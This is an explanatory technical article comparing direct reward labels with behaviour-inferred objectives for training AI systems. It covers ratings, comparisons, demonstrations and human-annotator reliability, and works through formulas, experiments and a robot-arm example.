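# Direct labels and behaviour-inferred objectives as sources of reward for AI training

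## What is a direct reward label, and what does it mean to infer a reward from behaviour?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, the outcome is given a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-reward outcomes become more common. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each outcome, or to each step towards it. In chess, the rule can be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. For most of what people want from AI systems, nobody knows how to write such a rule. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. The reward function would have to be a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task often leads to behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted.

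People can supply a reward for AI training in two ways. They can label outcomes directly, by marking a result as a success or a failure, rating it, or writing a program that tests it, and training then uses the label as the reward. Alternatively, an algorithm can infer which reward function would explain people's actions, such as the demonstrations they gave, the options they picked, or the items they clicked. The inferred reward function is a behaviour-inferred objective. Inferring it always requires an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions, because without one, their actions aren't evidence of their goals.

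Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule (today almost always a neural network) that picks the next action from the present situation. For a robot arm, the situation might be a camera image and the action a motor command. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe language models in the same terms. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and taking the action adds that token to the text. Only the reward is missing, because nothing in the text corresponds to winning a game. A full run of situations and actions is called a trajectory, which for a language model is one complete answer.

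Policies learn from far more trajectories than people could judge. Christiano and colleagues say that training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which makes it prohibitively expensive for a person to judge every moment. A second network, called the reward model, therefore learns from the outcomes people have judged and predicts the reward for the rest, and the policy trains against these predictions. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. An automatic outcome check, such as a unit test for code or an answer match in mathematics, needs no reward model because it can run on every outcome.

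Developers now often train a single language model with several of these sources. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides post-training (all training after a model has learned to predict text) into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model imitates example answers. Preference tuning uses people's comparisons of answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks.

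### From outcome checks to clicks

The sources fall into a rough order by how much one must assume to get a reward from them. An automatic check requires only the assumption that the test measures what people want, which can fail because code can pass its tests and still be wrong. A success label from a person also requires the assumption that the person saw the outcome correctly. A rating also requires the assumption that a score of 7 means the same thing from one day to the next and from one rater to another.

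Comparisons require a new kind of assumption. The person says only which of two outcomes is better, so inferring the size of the reward requires a model of how people choose. Inferring a reward from a demonstration also requires such a model, along with a guess at what else the demonstrator could have done and how skilled they were. Implicit feedback, meaning traces of ordinary use such as clicks or viewing time, requires all of this plus an account of what the person noticed and why they acted, because they weren't judging anything.

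### Labels taken at face value

For ratings, the usual objective is squared error. If $v_i$ is the score a person gave to trajectory $\xi_i$ and $\hat r(\xi_i)$ is the reward model's prediction, training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(v_i-\hat r(\xi_i)\big)^2 .$$

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses this loss for ratings from 1 to 10, where $\hat r(\xi_i)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of the trajectory. The average rating minimises squared error, so if three raters give one outcome a 2, a 3 and a 4, their ratings move the model's prediction towards 3.

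Success labels call for cross-entropy. The model outputs a probability $\hat p_i$ that outcome $i$ is a success, the label $y_i$ is 1 or 0, and training minimises

$$L=-\sum_{i}\big[y_i\log\hat p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat p_i)\big].$$

A model that gives an outcome a 90% chance of success incurs a loss of 0.11 if the outcome is labelled a success and 2.30 if it is labelled a failure, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts the true frequency of success among outcomes it cannot distinguish. The predicted probability then serves as the reward.

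Both losses treat the label as the quantity of interest, which is disputable for ratings. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) hold in *MAVRL* that a rating gives only ordinal information, meaning that it places an outcome in a category above or below others but does not specify the distances between categories. They instead use the ordered logit model, which assumes that the person has a noisy impression of the outcome's reward and that cutpoints divide the range of impressions into categories. The cutpoints need not be evenly spaced, so the step from "bad" to "neutral" can be larger or smaller than the step from "neutral" to "good".

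Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, also treat ratings as an order. White and colleagues (2024) had used a cross-entropy loss for rating classes, which pushes every trajectory in a class towards the midpoint of that class, even if some "good" trajectories are much better than others. Kharyal and colleagues instead draw one trajectory from each class, rank the draws by predicted reward, and penalise the squared difference between predicted rank and rating. Suppose three trajectories have ratings 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is then (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, regardless of how far apart the predicted rewards are. A rating is therefore a direct label if the model is trained with squared error to predict the rating itself as the reward, but not under the ordinal losses, which use it as evidence for inferring a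 reward.

### Comparisons

Researchers disagree about whether comparisons are direct labels or behaviour from which a reward is inferred. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) classifies them as explicit labels, along with step-by-step reward annotation, and separates them from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar count training on comparisons as inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward from demonstrated behaviour. Both views are reasonable, because comparisons share features with labels and with behaviour. As with a label, the person judges on purpose and knows that the answer will count as a judgment. But an answer such as "the left one" is not a number, so to get one an algorithm has to treat the answer as a choice and infer which rewards would have made it likely.

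Nearly everyone answers that question with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The chance that a person prefers outcome A to outcome B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}} .$$

Two options with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, its chance is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

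One way to derive the Bradley-Terry formula is from random utility, a model that Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, take from the economics of discrete choice. The person perceives each outcome's reward with some error and picks whichever looks better at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the formula follows exactly. If the errors had a different distribution, the same rewards would produce somewhat different choice frequencies.

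Training maximises the likelihood of the answers that people gave, which is the same as minimising

$$L=-\sum_{(w,l)}\log\sigma\big(\hat r(w)-\hat r(l)\big),$$

where $w$ is the winner of each comparison and $l$ the loser. Say the model puts one outcome 2 points above another. If the person agrees, the loss is 0.13 and the rewards barely move. If the person picks the other outcome, the loss is 2.13, and the pull on the two rewards is about seven times as strong. Over many comparisons the gap settles where predicted and actual frequencies match.

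Christiano and colleagues made some practical changes to this scheme. They split ties evenly between the two outcomes and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because under the plain formula the error rate shrinks towards zero as the gap grows, while people still sometimes press the wrong button.

The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward does not change its predictions. Christiano and colleagues handle this by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero. Zeng and colleagues note that fixing the reward of one reference action is enough to make the solution unique. A separate reward model is optional. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut for language models, expresses the reward gap between two answers through the policy's own log-probabilities and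 fits those to the comparisons using the same likelihood. Sun and van der Schaar still class it as inverse reinforcement learning because it is derived from a latent reward.

### Demonstrations and traces of use

A demonstration can train a policy without any reward. In imitation learning, the policy learns to produce the recorded action in the recorded situation, and Sun and van der Schaar observe that language models' pre-training and instruction tuning both work this way. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function under which the recorded behaviour was sensible. A policy can then learn from that reward by trial and error, as it would from any other.

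The best-known objective comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to learn what taxi drivers care about when they choose a route. They described each route $\xi$ by a list of 22 counts $f(\xi)$, such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of hard left turns, and took the reward to be a weighted sum of the counts, $\theta^\top f(\xi)$. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average counts. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that adds no preference beyond what the counts imply. It has the form

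$$P(\xi\mid\theta)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top f(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi'}e^{\theta^\top f(\xi')}} .$$

Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and routes with higher rewards are exponentially more likely. Training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated routes as probable as possible. Each step compares the average counts in the demonstrations with the counts predicted under the current weights, and moves the weights by the difference. If the drivers made fewer hard left turns than predicted, the weight on hard left turns goes down.

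The data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. On 7,403 trips outside the training set, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always picks the fastest route. This is good evidence that the method predicts drivers' routes, but weaker evidence about their true reward function, which nobody had on record. Ziebart and colleagues point out that a reward of zero everywhere makes any demonstration optimal.

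Learning from demonstrations requires extra assumptions, which enter through the formula's denominator. It sums over every route the driver could have taken, so someone has to specify those routes. Zeng and colleagues list the need for a complete set of options as a limitation of the approach. The learner also has to assume whether the driver chose a whole route or one turn at a time. Ziebart and colleagues give a small example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses turn by turn, the separate route has a probability of one half and the other two have a quarter each. A learner that makes the wrong assumption would infer a preference that the driver does not have.

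Implicit feedback can be treated the same way. When a person clicks one of ten items on a screen, the ten items are the menu, and an algorithm can look for the rewards that make the click likely. But the person may never have scrolled to the seventh item, or may have clicked by accident or out of irritation. The algorithm accounts for these possibilities only if someone includes them in the likelihood.

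### One formula for every kind of feedback

The formulas for comparisons and demonstrations look alike, and Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general framework on the resemblance. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, whether or not anyone laid the options out. If $\mathcal C$ is the set and $c^*$ the option the person took,

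$$P(c^*\mid r,\mathcal C)=\frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))}}{\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}} .$$

The grounding function $\psi$ maps each option to a robot trajectory, which has a reward. The number $\beta$ measures how rational the person is. At $\beta=0$ the person picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the best option more reliably. In the limit, every choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option has at least as much reward as any other. This model of choice is called Boltzmann rationality. With two trajectories as the options and $\beta=1$, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model, and with all possible trajectories as the options, it is the maximum-entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues.

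The framework is most useful for feedback that has no obvious meaning as a reward. When a person switches a robot off, the options are to press the button or do nothing. The framework maps pressing the button to the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is from then on, and doing nothing to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The press then counts as a comparison in which the person preferred the first trajectory. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to evidence that people give unintentionally. If a house has a paved path and an untrodden carpet, its occupants have evidently been walking around the carpet, and a robot can infer that it should do so too. Even a reward function that an engineer wrote by hand counts as a choice from all the functions the engineer might have written, and it is reliable mainly in the situations the engineer had in mind.

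The same treatment complicates even the simplest direct label, a pair of buttons for +1 and −1. An algorithm could use these numbers as the reward, but Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. The same trajectory can then get +1 from someone who expected worse and −1 from someone who expected better. In the framework, pressing −1 means that the person would have preferred the trajectory they expected.

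Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula using Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, or settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount $\epsilon$. Of all the choice patterns with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann formula gives the one with the highest entropy, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. The formula is therefore a reasonable default when we know nothing else about the person, but this is not evidence that people's actual errors follow the pattern, and sometimes they do not.

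Every kind of feedback has a probability given the reward, so an algorithm can combine several kinds by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward. It can also choose which kind to request next. Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated grid worlds with 50 different true reward functions. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards quickly but then stopped helping. Comparisons worked more slowly but ended with more precision, and the best plan was to begin with demonstrations and finish with comparisons. The simulated people always chose the best option, so the experiment measured how much information each kind of feedback could carry and didn't test how well real people would supply it.

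Researchers still use the framework. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops. However, the sum over all options is usually too large to compute. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists workarounds, including finite state spaces, linear rewards and sampling. Metz and colleagues avoid the sum by turning each demonstration into a comparison in which it is preferred to random behaviour. Baur and colleagues keep a separate likelihood for each kind of feedback but drop the single formula. For stops, they model the chance of an intervention as increasing as the robot's mistakes accumulate, so the timing of a stop provides information in addition to whether it happens.

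### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf, and only three trajectories are possible. In A the robot drops the cup, in B it leaves the cup on the edge of the shelf, and in C it sets the cup down safely in the middle. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 3. The person knows these rewards, but the learning algorithm is not given them. We use $\beta=1$ throughout.

| | A (drops the cup) | B (edge of shelf) | C (middle of shelf) |
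|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Success label | failure | failure | success |
| Rating as bad / neutral / good, coded 0 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Chance of winning a comparison with B | 26.9% | – | 88.1% |
| Share of demonstrations | 4.2% | 11.4% | 84.4% |

If a rater reports the rewards as exact numbers, a model fitted with squared error recovers them as 0, 1 and 3. If the rater uses a three-word scale coded as 0, 1 and 2, the fitted model puts C as far above B as B is above A, although the true gap between C and B is twice the gap between B and A. Real ratings also vary. Under an ordered logit model with cutpoints at 0.5 and 2, trajectory B is rated "bad" 38% of the time, "neutral" 35% and "good" 27%. The success label is simpler still and does not distinguish a broken cup from a precarious one.

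If C beats B in one comparison, C is probably better, but the result doesn't show by how much. Estimating the gap takes repeated comparisons. Out of 1,000, C should win about 881, and the natural logarithm of 881/119 is 2.0, which is the true gap. The estimate depends on the 119 "mistakes". If a person never made mistakes, they would choose C every time, and the algorithm could not distinguish a gap of 20 from a gap of 200.

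A single demonstration of C tells the algorithm more than a single comparison does, because it is evidence for C over both A and B, but it leaves A and B unranked. From 1,000 demonstrations (844 of C, 114 of B and 42 of A), the algorithm can recover both reward gaps from the ratios, as with comparisons, but only if it has the right value of $\beta$. At $\beta=0.5$ the same three rewards would produce shares of 63%, 23% and 14%, and an algorithm that still assumed $\beta=1$ would infer gaps half their true size. The algorithm also needs to have the right list of options the person can carry out. Suppose the person steers the arm with a joystick too clumsy for C and therefore demonstrates B. If C is on the algorithm's list, it infers that the person prefers cups on the edge of shelves. A rater could have prevented this error by giving C a high score, which takes no steering skill.

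### A short history, and five criteria

The two lines of work developed separately. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from optimal behaviour and noted that a large set of reward functions fits any such behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a policy can perform nearly as well as the expert even if the algorithm never finds the expert's reward. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single best guess with a probability distribution over rewards, and the maximum-entropy method followed a year later. Meanwhile, other researchers had people score an agent's behaviour directly, as in Knox and Stone's TAMER system in 2009. Comparisons became prominent in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip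 from about an hour of human feedback. The same method, with answers in place of video clips, was used to train ChatGPT. More recently, direct labels have returned in automated form. Lambert credits Tülu 3 with introducing verifiable rewards into the training of instruction-following models and DeepSeek R1 with scaling them up for reasoning.

The choice among these sources depends on five properties. Noise is the scatter in repeated judgments of the same outcome, and more data averages it out. Bias is an error that leans in one direction, such as a preference for long answers, and more data only makes the algorithm fit it more closely. Identifiability is whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the reward, and which changes to the reward would remain undetectable. Comparisons, for example, never fix its zero point. Resource use is the money and time each piece of feedback takes,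 including experts' wages where only experts can provide it. Scalability is how resource use and quality change as the number of outcomes grows and the tasks become too hard for people to judge or demonstrate.

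## Are people more reliable when they score or when they compare?

Scores seem to carry more information than comparisons. A score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values and a comparison only two, and anyone who has the scores can sort them to get the comparisons. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, makes this precise. Processing data cannot add information about whatever produced the data, so an estimate from sorted scores can never be better than the best estimate from the scores themselves.

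Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, accept the theorem but deny that it applies to people. The theorem covers comparisons computed from scores, so it would apply to people only if they compared two items by scoring each one in their heads and checking which score was higher. If they perceive the difference more directly, their comparisons can contain fewer errors than comparisons computed from their scores. Researchers can test this by asking one group to score items and another to compare them, then counting the mistakes in each group's ordering.

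### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues ran seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 100 workers per task and randomly assigned each worker to score the items or to compare them in pairs. Five tasks had correct answers: the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs, the distances between American cities, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, and the pitch of piano notes. In the other two, workers gave opinions on advertising taglines and on the relevance of images to the search query "Internet".

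To measure both groups the same way, Shah and colleagues turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score. A tie counted as half an error. For the opinion tasks, "error" means how often workers disagreed with each other.

*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) revised many of the 2014 figures. The table gives the revised figures, with the 2014 figure in brackets where it differs. Times are medians for the whole task.

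| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 6% | 17% (18%) | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| City distances | 17% | 20% (46%) | 84 s | 144 s (305 s) |
| Misspelled words | 40% | 42% (46%) | 316 s (144 s) | 525 s |
| Piano notes | 20% | 29% (31%) | 66 s | 134 s |
| Taglines | 44% (29%) | 42% (31%) | 251 s | 342 s |
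| Image relevance | 31% (22%) | 35% (27%) | 105 s | 185 s |

In the 2014 version, comparing beats scoring on all seven tasks, most strikingly on city distances, where the gap is 29 percentage points. In the revision, that gap shrinks to 3 points, and scoring does slightly better on taglines. The 2016 journal article repeats the revised figures, so they are the better guide. Comparing still beats scoring on six of the seven tasks in those figures, but only the gaps for circles and piano notes are clearly larger than chance would produce, based on a rough calculation that treats all answers as independent.

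In *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020) pooled six of the tasks (all except the circles) and tested whether the direct comparisons and the converted scores followed the same distribution. The distributions differed (p = 0.003), so the format does change people's answers, although this test does not show which answers are more accurate.

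The comparing group also finished sooner on every task, mostly because it had fewer questions. Rastogi and colleagues had 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 converted from scores, across six tasks with 74 items in total. With 100 workers per task, that works out at one comparison per worker for every two items. Comparing ten photographs therefore meant answering about five questions, while scoring them meant answering ten. A comparison took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as a score.

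Other studies find that the time saved by comparing depends on what scoring involves. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight people judged how well captions matched images. A comparison took 9.5 seconds on average, only slightly less than the 10.2 seconds for a rating from 1 to 5, because much of the time went on reading and a comparison has twice as much to read. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), scoring meant working through an expert-written rubric, a list of criteria that each earn points. That took a median of 4.73 minutes, against 1.92 minutes for a comparison. The comparisons also recovered the outputs' known quality levels better than the rubrics did.

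### How much noise can scores have before comparisons win?

Making fewer errors per answer when comparing does not guarantee a better final estimate, because each comparison gives only the order of two items. Shah and colleagues therefore ask which format gives a smaller error after $n$ answers spread evenly over $d$ items. Each item has a true quality between $-B$ and $B$. A score equals the quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$ (c for cardinal). In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two qualities plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$ (o for ordinal), and names the item that seems better. This is the Thurstone model of 1927, which differs from the Bradley-Terry model only in the shape of the noise.

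The theorem concerns the minimax risk, which is the expected squared error of the best possible estimation method on the qualities that are hardest for it. For scores, the risk per item is

$$R_{\text{score}}=\sigma_c^2\,\frac{d}{n}.$$

Each item receives $n/d$ scores, and averaging them divides the noise variance by that number. For comparisons, the theorem gives a range:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n}\;\le\;R_{\text{comp}}\;\le\;\frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\sigma_o^2\,\frac{d}{n},\qquad \kappa=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\Big)\Big[1-\Phi\!\Big(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\Big)\Big].$$

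Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The largest possible gap between two items is $2B$, so $\kappa$ is the chance that the better item wins a comparison with that gap, multiplied by the chance that it loses. If the best item almost always beats the worst, $\kappa$ is close to zero and the upper bound becomes very large. As with the robot's cup, the size of a gap can be estimated only if the weaker item sometimes wins, so comparisons can have too little noise as well as too much.

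Both risks are proportional to $d/n$, so the numbers of items and answers cancel, and the choice depends only on $\sigma_c$, $\sigma_o$ and $B$. Comparisons are certain to have lower risk if $5\sigma_o^2/\kappa^2<\sigma_c^2$, and scores are certain to have lower risk if $0.0008\,\kappa\,\sigma_o^2>\sigma_c^2$. Between these two conditions, the theorem doesn't determine which is better.

That middle region is very wide. For example, with ten items, 900 answers, $B=1$ and $\sigma_o=1$, each item gets 90 scores or each of the 45 pairs gets 20 comparisons. Since $\Phi(2)=0.977$, $\kappa$ is 0.022. The theorem then guarantees that comparisons do better only if the noise in the scores has a standard deviation above 100, on a quality scale that is 2 units wide. It guarantees that scores do better only if that standard deviation is below 0.004, and any realistic value lies between these two limits.

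The bounds are loose. The upper bound in this example is about 10,000 times $d/n$, but Shah and colleagues found errors of at most 9 times $d/n$ in the 2015 simulations with the same noise and $B$. They leave the exact boundary between the formats to future work. Lee and Courtade have since improved the lower bounds in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

Standard large-sample theory gives a more useful answer for the example. A comparison between two equal items carries 0.64 units of Fisher information about their difference (more information means a smaller estimation error), and a comparison between items 2 units apart carries 0.13. The error per item is then between 0.007 and 0.034, depending on how spread out the qualities are. The error for scores is $0.011\,\sigma_c^2$. Comparisons are therefore more accurate if $\sigma_c$ is above about 1.8, and scores are more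 accurate if it is below about 0.8.

This also shows that the sorting argument would be right if people compared two items by silently scoring both. The difference between two scores has noise of $\sqrt2\,\sigma_c$, so $\sigma_o=1$ would mean $\sigma_c=0.71$, and scores would be the better choice. But in the journal version, Shah et al. conclude from the Mechanical Turk errors that people's comparisons typically have less noise than $\sqrt2\,\sigma_c$.

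Shah and colleagues also estimated the true values from the answers of five randomly chosen workers per format, repeating this 100 times for three tasks. The squared error per item was almost the same for misspelled words (0.358 from comparisons and 0.350 from scores), but comparisons gave a lower error for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508) and city distances (0.168 against 0.330). Comparisons also recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

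The city-distance result needs caution. The scores had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the true distances, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect order. Yet the revised error rate of 20% implies that a single worker's scores put 80% of the checked pairs in the right order, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.6. Either a few wild guesses distorted the averages, or the 0.085 figure, which is the same in the 2014 and 2015 versions, comes from the same data as the old error rate of 46%.

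### Experts who use the same scale differently

The theorem assumes that errors in scores average out to zero. But real annotators can differ in calibration, giving different scores to the same quality, and one annotator's standard can drift during a long session. Comparisons avoid much of this problem. If an annotator scores everything one point too high, the extra point cancels when they compare two items, and slow drift nearly cancels because they judge both items at once.

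*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured these differences among specialists in Chinese painting. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each expert rated the 50 paintings in their category from 1 to 5, then, after a two-day break, compared 612 pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed. Before rating, the experts studied reference paintings that illustrated the levels of the scale, which they could consult again at any time.

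Despite this help, the experts used the scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, so a 3 was above one expert's average and below another's. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. A reward model trained on the pooled scores would treat these habits as differences in quality, unless all the experts had scored the same paintings or someone had adjusted the scores for each expert's average and spread.

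Experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them. Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking and correlated it with the whole panel's ranking. The correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings based on scores. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Comparisons also better separated paintings that the experts had jointly classed as high, medium or low in quality, with 92% of triplets in the right order, against 86% for scores. This last measure is the closest to accuracy, because the others would be high even if the experts shared a mistake.

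Differences in calibration between experts cannot explain these gaps, because an expert who adds a point to every score still produces the same ranking. Such differences cannot explain the Mechanical Turk results either, because each converted comparison used two scores from one worker. Two other explanations remain plausible in the painting study. A five-point scale forces ties among 50 paintings, especially for an expert who gives mostly 1s and 5s. The comparison rankings also rest on far more data. The 45,900 comparisons took about 108 expert-hours, while the 3,750 scores took about 7.

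Zhao and colleagues also converted the scores into wins, losses and ties on the same 612 pairs, so that each outcome could be matched with the direct comparison of that pair. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when comparing directly and on 28.7% when the outcomes came from scores. This reduces the worry about unequal data, but not the worry about ties. Another weakness is that the experts always rated first, so they already knew the paintings when they began comparing.

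Minni and colleagues' caption study has a similar problem. Pairs of raters agreed on 85% of comparisons derived from ratings, 90% of direct comparisons between captions of one image and 95% of direct comparisons between different images. But the pairs with different images differed in quality by an average of 2.6 points on a 5-point scale, which made them easier to compare and must explain some of the extra agreement.

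People also make errors when they compare. When Zhao and colleagues repeated pairs to check consistency, the experts gave the same answer between 78% and 93% of the time. Some experts never declared a tie, while one did so for about a quarter of pairs. Every expert also chose the painting labelled A more often than the one labelled B, with shares from 53% to 70%. If the labels were assigned at random, this is a bias towards A unrelated to quality.

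A ranking from comparisons also has no natural units, and comparisons within each category cannot show whether the best landscape is better than the best flower painting. Zhao and colleagues therefore combined scoring with comparison. They picked a few paintings whose scores the experts nearly agreed on, used these as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale, and used the comparisons to order the rest. They fitted the combined scores with two statistical methods, whose results differed by 0.157 points on average, compared with 0.282 without the fixed points.

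### What if people distort their ratings?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, study how distorted ratings affect the policy that an algorithm learns from them. In a contextual bandit, the algorithm sees a situation, takes one action and gets a reward. Ji and colleagues assume that a person reports

$$\tilde r=h(r,\epsilon),\qquad \bar h(r)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[h(r,\epsilon)],$$

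where $r$ is the true reward, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\bar h(r)$ is the expected rating. The function $\bar h$ must be strictly increasing, so better actions get higher ratings on average. An older model simply adds an unknown bias to each rating. Under that model a bad action can have the highest expected rating, and then no amount of data reveals the best action. The newer model rules this out, but still lets people stretch or compress the scale.

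In their main example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and

$$h(r,\epsilon)=r^2+r^2\,\epsilon|\epsilon|,\qquad \bar h(r)=r^2 .$$

Rewards of 0.1 and 0.2 get expected ratings of 0.01 and 0.04, so a gap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.03. The same gap between 0.8 and 0.9 grows to 0.17. Both pairs stay in the right order, but the algorithm needs much more data to distinguish two poor actions. The noise also grows with the reward, and large errors are more common than under a normal distribution.

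The average of $n$ ratings is typically off by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. Because a reward of $r$ appears as $r^2$, the algorithm cannot reliably distinguish rewards below roughly $n^{-1/4}$ from zero. Ji and colleagues prove that in the worst case the learned policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times $\sigma n^{-1/4}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\epsilon$, even if the data cover every action equally. For unbiased comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model, the shortfall is at most a constant times $n^{-1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the shortfall therefore takes 16 times as many ratings but only about 4 times as many comparisons.

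Ratings can work even worse when the data cover some actions poorly. The usual precaution is to lower the estimated reward of actions with few ratings, by an amount based on the variance of the noise. Ji and colleagues construct a case where this fails because rare but very large errors make a bad action look good, and the policy's shortfall stays constant however large the dataset grows. An algorithm that knew the full distribution of the noise could avoid this, but nobody knows that distribution for human raters.

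These results favour comparisons when ratings are strongly distorted, but only if the dataset is large enough. The constant in the bound for comparisons grows exponentially with the range of rewards and the square root of the number of situation-action pairs. With 100 such pairs and rewards of up to 1, one factor in the constant is about 22,000.

The contest is also uneven, since it pits distorted ratings against undistorted comparisons. Ji and colleagues therefore analyse a second case, in which people compare the distorted rewards $\bar h(r)$ instead of the true ones. For a choice between two actions, with ordinary additive noise in the ratings, they show that

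$$\frac{n_{\text{rate}}}{n_{\text{pref}}}<0.25\,\sigma^2,$$

where $n_{\text{rate}}$ and $n_{\text{pref}}$ are the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to find the better action with a given confidence. Expected ratings lie between 0 and 1, so $\sigma=2$ would already be noise twice as wide as the whole scale. At any noise level up to that, ratings need fewer samples. Part of the reason is that the Bradley-Terry model has a fixed amount of noise, which is large for rewards that differ by at most 1.

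Ji and colleagues infer that comparisons work well in practice because people distort them less than scores. That is plausible, but the theorems only show what follows if it is true. Evidence for it has to come from experiments like those above, in which the advantage of comparisons varies a great deal.

### What depends on the task, and what on the format

Calibration problems are inherent in scoring, so any scheme that pools scores from several people, or from one person over a long time, has to deal with them. Comparisons largely avoid these problems on every task, but they have no fixed units.

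The difference in noise between scoring and comparing depends on the task. Comparing helped most with circles and piano notes, where people can see or hear a difference without putting a number on either item. It helped little with misspelled words, probably because people still have to find the errors in both paragraphs. Subjectivity alone does not predict how much comparing helps. Among the painting experts, it helped most with overall quality and artistic conception and least with colour, but on Mechanical Turk it brought no gain for taglines. Zhao and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings and rankings often conflict even when the same people provide both, which matters for judging chatbot answers.

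Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few pilot answers in each format on items with known values, measuring the noise, and then choosing a format. This works well for distances or ages. For taglines, paintings and most chatbot answers, nobody knows the true values, so a pilot can measure only how far people agree, and a bias they all share would make a format look better.

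## How much of a reward function can each source determine with unlimited data?

More answers reduce noise, but they cannot distinguish between two reward functions that predict the same answers. Even with unlimited data, several functions nearly always fit, and these form the feasible set. The size of this set matters, as does whether its functions lead to the same behaviour.

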